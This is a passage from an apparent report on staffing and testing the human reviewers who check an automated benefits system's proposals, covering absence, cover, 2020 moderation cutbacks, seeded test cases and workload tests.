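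An absence rate of 10% is not unusually high. A full-time British employee who takes only the legal minimum of paid holiday is off for about 20 days a year besides public holidays, or 8% of working days. UK workers lost another 2.0% of working hours to sickness in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics, and public-sector workers had some of the highest rates.

### How many people the roster needs

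The chance that all ten reviewers are in is 0.9^10, or 35%, so at least one is away on 65% of days. Two or more are away on 26% of days, and with two away, the remaining eight are 30 cases short. Those present can leave the extra cases for the next day or spend less time on every case. The Second Circuit's judges may have spent less time on each case when five of the court's 13 seats were vacant.

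A reviewer handles 26.25 cases on a day at work, which comes to 23.6 a day after allowing for absence. To keep utilisation at 0.85, the agency therefore needs:

240 ÷ (0.85 × 26.25 × 0.9) ≈ 12 people

| People on the roster | Average capacity (cases a day) | Utilisation | Days with too few reviewers for 240 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 236 | 1.02 | 65% |
| 11 | 260 | 0.92 | 30% |
| 12 | 284 | 0.85 | 11% |
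| 13 | 307 | 0.78 | 3% |

The two extra people also help clear the backlog after a peak. Ten reviewers would clear the backlog from the two-week peak in 61 working days only if all of them were present every day. With normal absence, ten reviewers would never clear it, while twelve would need about 27 days.

### Absences that come together

These percentages apply only if reviewers' absences are independent, but parents want the same school holidays off and colleagues catch the same flu. Suppose the absence rate is 7% for most of the year and 25% in one week out of six, which still averages 10%. During the high-absence weeks, the twelve-person team can handle an average of only 236 cases a day and has too few reviewers on 61% of days.

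Holidays probably cause more of this clustering than illness does. Sickness absence among English health service staff was 5.9% in December 2025 (NHS England, *NHS Sickness Absence Rates, January 2026*, 2026) and 5.0% the following April (NHS England, *NHS Sickness Absence Rates, April 2026*, 2026). This seasonal difference is fairly small, although an outbreak in one office could cause a much sharper rise in absence.

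Green, Savin and Savva (2013), in *Nursevendor Problem*, recorded last-minute absences over ten months in the emergency department of a large New York hospital. Day shifts had about 11 scheduled nurses, and the absence rate had a standard deviation of 8.0 percentage points. Independent absences would give about 7.9, so there was little sign of clustering. But these figures exclude absences announced in time to change the schedule, and therefore most holidays. For holidays, a manager can at least limit how many people book the same week off.

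The same nurses were more likely to be absent when they could expect a heavy workload. On average 7.3% were absent, and the rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each extra nurse scheduled. The data come from one department, and nobody assigned the schedules at random, though union rules and late changes caused much of the variation in them. If reviewers behave similarly, understaffing increases absence. Green and colleagues point out that a manager who treats the absence rate as fixed won't notice this effect, because the understaffed team's absence rate will be exactly what the manager assumed.

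Absence does most damage when it coincides with a peak. In Whitt (2005), in *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, the number of callers and the share of staff present are both uncertain, and both may depend on something like the weather. In the simplest version of Whitt's model, the work left over is:

L = max(0, λ − γs)

Here λ is the number of arrivals, s is the number that the full roster could handle, and γ is the share of staff present. In a call centre, L is the number of callers who hang up; at the agency, it is the number of cases that join the backlog. In a week with 450 cases a day, a roster of twelve reviewers would leave about 167 cases a day unfinished at the usual 10% absence and 214 at 25%.

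### Teams of two

Sixteen of the agency's 60 hard cases a day involve the accounts of self-employed claimants, and only two reviewers are trained to review them. These cases take 480 minutes a day, and the two specialists have 630, so they have enough time on average. But at least one of them is away on 19% of days, and both are away on 1%, or two to three days a year.

When one specialist is on holiday, the other can review only ten or eleven of the 16 cases. After a week, about 27 are waiting. If the second specialist then falls ill for a week, all 27 pass the five-day deadline and take effect without review, even though the rest of the team is at work.

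The 19% figure also assumes that both people have the average absence rate. *Nurse Absenteeism and Staffing Strategies for Hospital Inpatient Units*, a study of two American hospitals, stresses that individual nurses' absence rates differ. If one specialist were away on 20% of days, because of a long-term illness, for instance, the pair would be incomplete on 28% of days. If a third specialist were trained and each of the three were away on 10% of days, fewer than two would be present on only 2.8% of days.

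### Counting capacity by person and by day

A table of how many cases each reviewer can take records capacity better than a headcount. The fraud dataset in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) includes such a table for 50 simulated analysts, along with synthetic applications to open bank accounts and the analysts' decisions. The dataset is for testing software that divides cases between a model and human analysts.

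The table has a row for each batch of cases and a column for each analyst. If the agency treated each day as a batch, it would enter 26 for a reviewer who is present and 0 for one who is away, and each row's total would be that day's reviewer capacity. Specialists would need a separate table.

Alves and colleagues vary the table to create test scenarios. All analysts are present in some scenarios, while half are missing from each batch in others. The analysts' capacities are either equal or vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. Batches contain 250 or 5,000 cases, and the team may take up to 20% or 50% of them.

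Absence usually made little difference to the cost of errors. The exception was a method that predicts each analyst's mistakes and assigns a whole batch at once to keep the expected cost low. When people could take half the cases, having half the analysts absent raised this method's error cost by about 2%, presumably because the best analyst for a case was more often away.

Losing half its members would harm a real team's work more than it does in the simulation, because the simulated analysts' mistakes depend on the case and the model's score, not on how rushed they are. The dataset is more useful for checking that assignment software respects each person's limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a follow-up with teams of nine simulated experts, explains that without such limits, the software would send every case to one expert if that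 person were better than everyone else at every kind of case.

### Deputies and other forms of cover

A deputy needs training in the type of case, a working login to the same records, and the authority to overrule the system without first asking the absent reviewer. Under the ICO's audit toolkit, reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, with no exception for deputies. HMRC's temporary staff, for example, did not cover the payroll check.

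Deputies also need recent practice. Suppose a deputy who hasn't reviewed a case for months has a checking skill (k) of 0.10 per minute instead of 0.15. At 12 minutes per case, the deputy would catch 63% of wrong proposals. Catching 75% would take 18 minutes per case, so the deputy could handle only about 17 cases a day instead of 26. The agency would then have replaced only two-thirds of the missing capacity, even though the rota showed a full team. Having deputies review real cases for, say, a day every fortnight would keep them in practice and reveal expired passwords before they are needed in an emergency.

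| Form of cover | How soon it helps | Likely effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-trained staff from another team | The same day, if that team can spare them | Close to normal with regular practice |
| On-call reviewers | Within hours | Close to normal with regular practice |
| Contractors | Weeks, or a day or two if they already have training and access | Lower at first, and staff must check their work |
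| Overtime | The same day | Good for short periods, then probably worse as people tire |

*Nurse Staffing Under Absenteeism* describes how hospitals cross-train nurses and keep pools of staff who can move between units. This works less well if the same flu or workload peak affects both the team lending staff and the team borrowing them. The agency's appeals officers might cover well for absent reviewers in an ordinary week, but a week of hurried reviews would soon give them more appeals to handle.

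Overtime can easily cover one absence. If one of the ten reviewers is away, the other nine can make up the 315 missing minutes by working 35 extra minutes each. If three are away, the remaining seven would each have to work 135 extra minutes. They could hardly keep that up, and if they react to heavy workloads as the New York nurses did, some of them may soon be absent too.

Contractors are better suited to a long absence or a peak that the agency can predict. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) describes a call centre that has to decide on staffing before it knows how many people will call, so it risks either paying idle staff or losing callers. Sending some of the calls to an outside firm reduces that risk. The agency can use contractors in the same way only if they already know its rules and have access to its records.

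### When nobody is there

If cover fails, each case gets the default outcome. On an ordinary day, letting all 240 proposals take effect would cost 24 people money by mistake. Dropping them all would protect those 24 people but also discard the 216 correct proposals, so those overpayments would continue until the system detected them again. If the proposals wait while payments continue, reviewers return to a longer queue, and some claimants may build up debts, as the carers did.

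When a reviewer is absent, the best default for a proposal to stop someone's whole income is probably to hold it for a few days. The agency has to choose this default in advance, because the software must be able to hold a proposal past its deadline and the only manager who can order this may be the one who is ill. A manager who decides on the day may also be tempted to let proposals take effect without review to keep the backlog down. In Britain, that could require the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

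A temporary default needs an end date as well. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long a fallback will be used while developers repair a faulty AI system, and the same precaution makes sense when reviewers are absent. The agency could also issue fewer proposals on days when few reviewers are present.

Organisations can set different defaults for decisions with different consequences. Wrongly hiding a post, for example, is easier to put right than wrongly removing an account. When Twitter began to rely more on automated moderation in March 2020, it said it would not permanently suspend any account based solely on its automated systems (Michigan Public, 2020).

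### Moderators sent home in 2020

YouTube's automated systems normally send most suspect videos to human reviewers. Every quarter, the reviewers find that millions of these videos break no rules. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube reduced staffing in its offices and announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why the company removed more videos automatically when it had fewer reviewers, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

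The table gives totals from YouTube's enforcement reports, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |

The rise in removals looks unusually large when measured from the first quarter of 2020. YouTube had removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the increase over a year was about 27%.

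The appeals are stronger evidence that accuracy fell. Creators appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. If creators were about as selective as before, the systems were removing more videos that were harmless. We can't infer the overall share of wrong removals from the 50%, because nobody appealed against the other 97%.

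YouTube prepared for these mistakes by assigning extra staff to appeals and usually giving no strike for a video removed without human review. Three strikes within 90 days end a channel, so this policy kept creators from losing their accounts over most automated errors. In effect, YouTube moved much of its human review from before removal to after an appeal. Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing back more moderators by September.

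Facebook also sent its reviewers home that March, and in some areas it removed less. It acted on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. The figure had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so the decline began before most of the disruption. But Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) links the lower number to a shortage of reviewers and says that people couldn't review such graphic material at home. Facebook brought a small number of reviewers back to the office, because even fully trained reviewers could not always do the work remotely.

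The shortage also distorted the companies' figures. When Facebook had nobody to review appeals, it still let users say that they disagreed with a decision. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, it didn't count those responses as appeals, so a fall in appeals didn't mean that users had fewer complaints. YouTube has staff check a sample to estimate how often people watch videos that break its rules. For about four weeks from mid-March 2020, it had too few people to check the whole sample, and it warns that part of its data for that period may not be representative.

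## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The invented agency's 75% catch rate comes from a trial on old proposals. To find out whether reviewers still reach it during a peak, the agency has to measure it while they work. Its software already records how often reviewers change a proposal, how long each file stays open and how many claimants appeal. These figures don't measure the catch rate, and each can look acceptable even when reviewers miss most errors.

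### Override rates, timings and appeals

Suppose the agency compares two teams. Each team reviews 240 proposals, of which 24 are wrong, and each changes 24.

| | Team A changes | Team A confirms | Team B changes | Team B confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 wrong proposals | 18 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 216 right proposals | 6 | 210 | 18 | 198 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but Team A catches 75% of the wrong proposals and Team B only 25%. Someone who changed every tenth proposal without reading any would have the same override rate and catch about 10% of the wrong proposals. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separately recording errors caught, errors accepted, correct outputs needlessly changed, and unclear cases that the reviewer passes on.

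The override rate is more useful when compared with the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers change only 5%, they can catch at most half of the errors. But even an override rate that matches the error rate exactly, as Team B's does, doesn't show that reviewers are doing well.

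Timing logs have a similar limit. A file open for 20 seconds probably didn't get a proper review, but a long time may only mean that the reviewer left it open, as someone at the Texas laboratory apparently did for nearly 23 hours.

Appeals reveal only the errors that people contest, and they arrive weeks after the decision, when the peak may be over.

### Planting cases with known errors

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among real cases without the reviewer knowing. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used seeded cases in a hospital's breast-screening service (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists.

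The researchers began with cases whose correct answers they knew. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the women with normal scans had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The benefits agency could use old proposals that its appeals officers overturned. It should also write some proposals with deliberate errors, because a test set drawn only from appeals would miss the kinds of mistake that claimants rarely contest.

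The seeded cases have to look like the real ones and be about as hard. Evans and colleagues gave each mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, and chose tumours of varied type and difficulty. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Disguising seeded cases would be harder for the agency, because its reviewers check claimants against other records and would notice someone with no payroll history. It would need matching dummy entries in every linked system. A quarter of its seeded cases should be hard ones, such as disputed households, the same share as in the real queue.

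The agency would release the test cases at random times, spread them across reviewers, and intercept each decision before a payment stops or a letter goes out. At the hospital, the researchers kept the test cases out of the official results and revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The agency would be sensible to check the interception with a few dummy cases first.

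Scoring should cover needless changes as well as misses. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. The agency therefore needs some seeded cases in which the proposal is right. Gan and Gan combine the two results in a standard measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

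The hit rate is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct proposals that reviewers change. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Team A has a d′ of 2.6 and Team B has a d′ of 0.7, while someone choosing at random has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious gets more hits and more false alarms, so d′ can stay the same when the catch rate rises.

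Seeded cases also test reviewers only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If nobody at the agency has noticed that its system misreads a certain tenancy form, the test won't include that error.

The ICO's audit toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option for organisations, in which they supply deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI, to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. This seems to test whether reviewers stand by a sound objection, whereas a seeded case tests whether they notice the error. An organisation could reasonably do both.

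### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted test cases for decades. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared screeners' scores on these threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of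 the real items, a lower rate than for projected threats. A seeded score is therefore useful for comparing one period with another, but it may overstate the true catch rate.

The projected threats may have been too easy to spot. Screeners at one airport found 88% of them. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners there rate a sample of the images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

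Easy tests also make it hard to tell reviewers apart. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, probably because nearly everyone scored very highly. Experts prepared test bags at eight levels of difficulty for 74 checked-baggage screeners, whose scores had a correlation of 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Half of those test bags were harmless, so the airport could also measure false alarms.

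Studies using projected threats have measured how workload affects detection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace it held steady. In their own four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time. Again, the hit rate fell over a session only when the load was high and screeners sped up to cope.

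### Judging real decisions again

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the Australian government on groups of AI agents. To find errors that reviewers miss, it recommends planting known bad outputs among those that people have to approve. It also suggests establishing the right answer for past cases, with enough time and resources, and comparing it with what reviewers caught under a real workload.

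The agency could take a random sample of proposals from a peak week, hide the first reviewer's decisions, and give a senior colleague 24 minutes and access to extra records to review each one. Hiding the decisions matters because knowing an outcome can change how many errors a second reviewer finds. According to Evans and colleagues, estimates of how many cancers radiologists missed on earlier mammograms range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person rereading the scan knows that cancer appeared later.

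Blind re-review can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and it doesn't require imaginary claimants. However, it takes a lot of time. At the usual error rate, the agency would have to re-review about 2,190 proposals to find 219 wrong ones, which would take 876 hours at 24 minutes each. Reviewing 219 seeded errors at 12 minutes each would take 44 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

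Re-review can also overstate how many errors the first reviewers catch. In the agency's trial, a tenth of errors didn't show in the file at all. A senior colleague who had only the file would miss those too, and would find at most about 22 of an ordinary day's 24 errors. Reviewers who caught 18 would then seem to have a catch rate of 83% instead of 75%. Giving the senior colleague access to payroll records or having them call the claimant would reduce this problem. Whenever a re-review finds that someone lost money by mistake, the agency should restore the payment.

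Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking the override rate together with the time spent on each case and the share of seeded errors caught. If the override rate drops in a busy week but reviewers still catch the same share of seeded errors, the system may have produced better proposals. If that share drops too, reviewers are probably missing more real errors as well.

### How many seeded cases a test needs

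Small tests can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose reviewers catch 78% of seeded errors in quiet weeks, and the agency wants to be able to detect a fall to 66% at the peak. That is the same 12-point drop that its curve predicts when reviews shrink from 12 minutes to 8. The usual formula for the number of cases in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

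Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The test therefore needs about 219 seeded errors in the quiet period and another 219 at the peak. Detecting a fall from 75% to 63% takes 232 in each.

A ten-day peak of 400 cases a day brings 4,000 cases. If the agency adds seeded errors equal to 2% of these, it gets 80 results. With another 80 from a quiet period, it could reliably detect a fall in the share of seeded errors caught only if the fall were about 20 percentage points or more. Seeding all year would be better, because fifty ordinary days would give the agency 240 results to compare with the peak's 80, enough to detect a fall of about 16 points.

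The agency needs more cases if results cluster by reviewer, because ten cases from one careless person tell it less than one case from each of ten people. In the airport field study, about 10% of the variation in hits lay between screeners. If the agency tested one group in the quiet period and a different group at the peak, with 22 cases per person, clustering that strong would multiply the sample by:

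1 + (22 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.1

The study would need about 30 reviewers in each group, but it has ten. Testing the same ten people in both the normal and peak periods, with equal numbers of cases in each, removes most of the problem. Some extra uncertainty remains because people differ in how well they cope with pressure.

Seeding takes up reviewing time too. At the peak, eight seeded cases a day would take 96 minutes. Getting all 219 results within the ten days would require 22 cases a day, which would take 263 minutes, most of one reviewer's working day, when the team is already short.

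### Why heavy seeding can flatter reviewers

Planting many errors can also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In the original experiment on this prevalence effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

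The hospital study found a similar gap among experts. The radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers in their daily work, where about 1% of cases were cancers even with the test cases included. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six. Daily work and a research session differ in more than the number of cancers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that number. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in daily work, where the patients appeared to be real.

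*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) didn't reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

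Some experiments didn't find the usual effect:

- Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer.
- Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found that novices missed rare and common lesions equally often, while radiologists missed the most common type more.
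- In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing to.
- In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices adjusted to how common the cells were only when they received feedback.

All these studies used images, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to people reading benefit files. Still, expecting errors can change how carefully people look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two experiments in which experienced radiologists read the same chest X-rays after hearing different figures for how many were abnormal. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 30% to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%.

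At the agency, where 10% of proposals are already wrong, adding seeded errors equal to 2% of proposals raises the share of errors to about 12%, which reviewers would hardly notice. Adding 20% would raise it to 25%. Reviewers might then become more suspicious and catch more errors, but relax after the test. Where a system is wrong in just 1% of cases, 2% seeding would roughly triple the share of errors. The agency should at least use the same seeding rate in quiet and busy periods, so that if the test overstates how many errors reviewers normally catch, it does so in both.

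Permanent seeding might improve real reviews, which is partly why airports use it, but the benefit seems narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters. Adding trials with only one of the two letters, followed by feedback, helped people find that letter but not the other. If the agency planted mainly wrong-person matches, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but not miscalculated incomes, and their score would rise by more than the protection claimants get.

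### Fairness to the people being tested

A test large enough to measure a team's catch rate may be far too small to measure one reviewer's. When 2% of cases are seeded, each of the agency's reviewers sees about one seeded case every two days, or 50 in five months. If a reviewer catches 35 of those 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

A score's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Buser and colleagues say that a reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for comparing groups, but that results with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projected threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the last half-year, when most screeners scored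 highly and differed less, reaching 0.8 took 324 threats, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

These figures matter because airports act on the scores. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results. At the agency, a reviewer would need about two years to see 214 seeded cases, and their skill might well have changed by then.

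Reviewers should know that the agency plants test cases, even though they can't know which ones. The radiologists had all consented in writing, and the airport screeners knew about the monitoring. Reviewers should also be able to see later which cases they got wrong and dispute the official answer, since some benefit rules are open to interpretation.

The agency should be especially careful about blaming individuals for errors missed at peak workload. A reviewer with seven minutes for a case that needs 12 will miss more errors, however conscientious they are, and a manager decided how many reviewers to employ. Punishment could also make reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice, as higher stakes did in Johnson's experiment. If the agency penalised only missed errors, reviewers could protect themselves by changing every doubtful proposal.

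## Running a workload test

A workload test gives reviewers a set number of cases in a set time and measures their catch rate and backlog. Software engineers run similar tests on computer systems. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a paper on software testing in robotics, a load test raises the workload from low to peak levels to find the break point, where the system becomes unstable. A stress test goes beyond the expected peak or takes away some of the system's resources. For a review team, that means assigning more cases than the expected peak or removing some of the reviewers.

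### Choosing the workload

An organisation that has been running for a year has about 250 working days of arrival records. It needs to count the cases that arrived, because the number closed can hide a peak. At 12 minutes per case, the invented agency's ten reviewers can close at most about 262 cases a day, however many arrive. Daily totals are enough for a five-day deadline, but a team that must decide within hours needs hourly figures.

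The agency can take its median day, 240 cases, as the normal day. For a high but ordinary day, it could use the caseload exceeded on only one day in 20 outside known peaks. If that is 280 cases, ten reviewers have only 11.25 minutes per case.

Which credible peak is worst depends on length as well as daily volume. One day of 700 cases would add about 437 to the backlog, a week of 450 a day would add about 937, and ten days of 400 a day would add 1,375. The agency therefore tests the ten-day peak, although its daily volume is the lowest of the three.

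A new system has no history, but the agency can still estimate its peaks. If 5,000 claimants must renew by the same Friday and the system flags 8% of renewals, about 400 proposals will arrive together. Before changing a rule, staff can run the new version on last month's records and count the proposals it produces without acting on them.

The agency can also work out what a faulty data feed would do. If a payroll file doubled the recorded income of 3,000 people, the system might propose cutting all their payments overnight. Reviewers can decide only about 1,312 cases within the deadline, so nearly 1,700 people would lose money without a review. Almost all of these proposals would be wrong, compared with the usual one in ten, so a test that only multiplied ordinary cases would miss the problem. The agency should include a batch of near-identical errors in the test and see whether reviewers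 notice the pattern and know who can stop the remaining cuts.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has a useful standard for how extreme a test scenario should be. Under its *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022), firms test whether they could keep important services within set limits during a "severe but plausible" disruption. They should consider corrupted data, the absence of key people and the loss of an outside supplier. The rule contains no mention of human review, but a review team could face all three.

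### Four scenarios

The agency's main test combines two workloads with two staffing levels. Each reviewer has 5.25 hours a day for reviewing, so ten reviewers have a total of 3,150 minutes and eight have 2,520.

| Cases a day | Reviewers present | Minutes available per case | Utilisation | Catch rate if reviewers rush to keep up | Day the backlog passes its limit if they take 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
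| 240 | 10 | 13.1 | 0.91 | 75% (no need to rush) | Never |
| 240 | 8 | 10.5 | 1.14 | 71% | 36th |
| 400 | 10 | 7.9 | 1.52 | 62% | 10th |
| 400 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.90 | 55% | 6th |

The catch rates come from the curve the agency fitted to the results of its reviewers' trial. The backlog limit is 1,312 cases with ten reviewers and 1,050 with eight.

Reviewers have the required 12 minutes per case only on a normal day with everyone present. With a roster of ten, two or more people are away on about 26% of days, so having eight reviewers for 240 cases is closer to routine than to an emergency. If the ten-day peak arrives while two people are away, and the others refuse to rush, about 850 proposals will pass their deadline unreviewed, including about 85 that are wrong.

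Real reviewers would probably rush some cases and leave others for the next day. The agency can't predict that mix by arithmetic, so it also has to test reviewers.

### Why one day is too short

After one day with 400 cases, ten reviewers who spend 12 minutes per case have a backlog of about 137 cases, or half a day's work. Nobody has missed a deadline, so a one-day trial would look like a success, even though the same team exceeds its backlog limit on the tenth day.

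People can also work faster for a day than they could sustain. The radiologists in Edwards's experiment said they couldn't have kept up their faster pace. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for research on faster reading over prolonged periods.

Some evidence suggests that certain errors come late in a shift. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared findings that radiologists missed with findings they saw but misread. The missed findings came later in the shift (at the 24th case rather than the 18th) and at a faster pace (6.0 cases an hour rather than 5.0). The study compared errors only with other errors, so it doesn't show how much the overall error rate rises. Still, a trial that ended before lunch might leave out many of the missed findings.

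The test should also last as long as the team would have to cope alone. Gan and Gan recommend testing the whole interval before help arrives, rather than relying on a demonstration with every resource available. If contractors need three weeks to get access to the agency's records, the test should run for three weeks without them.

The test should cover recovery because the agency has so little spare capacity. If tired reviewers worked 9% more slowly than usual after the ten-day peak, the backlog wouldn't fall. The agency can't run an exercise for the 61 working days that recovery should take, but it can keep measuring pace and catch rate for two weeks after the pressure ends and use those figures to project the rest of the recovery.

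### Four ways to run the test

| Method | What it can show | Cost to the agency | How claimants are protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Whether time per case falls short, and how fast the backlog grows | An hour or two | No cases involved |
| Computer simulation | How peaks, absences and slow recovery combine over months | Perhaps two weeks of an analyst's time | No live cases involved |
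| Replay of past cases | The catch rate at different speeds | About 307 reviewer hours | Test decisions have no effect, and staff reopen cases if they find an old mistake |
| Staged rise in live volume | How reviewers behave under lasting pressure | A second review of every test case, plus some overtime | Payments continue until an unhurried colleague confirms the decision |

The calculation should come first because it costs almost nothing. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which is about AI and the demand for people who check work, gives the share of outputs that an organisation can check as:

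φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}

Here m is the share of checking that software can do alone, V is the available human capacity, κ is the human capacity each output requires, and G is the number of outputs. The agency's software does none of the checking, so m is 0. On a day with 400 cases, ten reviewers can check 66% of them and eight can check just over half. *Execution and Evaluation* stresses that the formula describes a capacity constraint and doesn't give the error rate of the unchecked outputs.

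A simulation repeatedly draws arrivals, absences and review times at random and follows the queue from day to day. It can cover the weeks when utilisation is above 1, where the waiting-time formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use no longer applies. But simulated reviewers behave only as programmed. The analysts that Alves and colleagues simulated don't make more mistakes when they are rushed. Deng counts each extra audit as one unit of review capacity, so an easy case uses as much as a hard one. The agency would need to supply review times, and catch rates at each speed, from tests with people.

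The agency can measure those catch rates by replay, giving reviewers closed cases with known answers, some at 12 minutes each and some at 7.9. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 63% takes 232 wrong proposals at each speed. If a quarter of the test cases contain wrong proposals, the test needs 928 cases at each speed, and the team would need nearly six full working days to review them all. Using only its spare time on ordinary days, the team would finish in about 68 working days.

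A smaller replay can give misleading results. In *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, Whitaker and Cox gave 21 student radiographers 30 X-rays each. The seven students with 15 seconds per image got 83% right, the seven with 30 seconds got 78%, and the seven with unlimited time got 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant. One very weak student may have lowered the unlimited group's score, and people leaving the room may have distracted those who stayed. The agency should test each reviewer at every speed, so that a weak reviewer affects the results for each speed equally.

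The test also needs many correct proposals. Gan and Gan calculate that in their example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would measure d′, which combines hits and false alarms, with a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 correct cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. At the agency, a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 62% with no change in false alarms would lower d′ by only about 0.37, so even the larger test might not detect it.

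The agency can run a live test without producing more proposals by giving one reviewer a larger share of the ordinary 240. That reviewer starts at 26 a day and rises in weekly steps to 30, 35 and then 40, which leaves 7.9 minutes per case. At the last step, the other nine reviewers handle the remaining 200 cases and recheck all 40. That takes 2,880 minutes and they have 2,835, so if nobody is away, five minutes of overtime each is enough. The main drawback is that the reviewer under test can still ask unhurried colleagues for advice, whereas in a real peak they would be busy too.

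### Raising the volume until review fails

A test at the expected peak shows whether the team passes, but not how much more it could handle. The PRA, which supervises British banks and insurers, has required firms to run reverse stress tests, which test the business plan to failure and identify what would cause it to fail.

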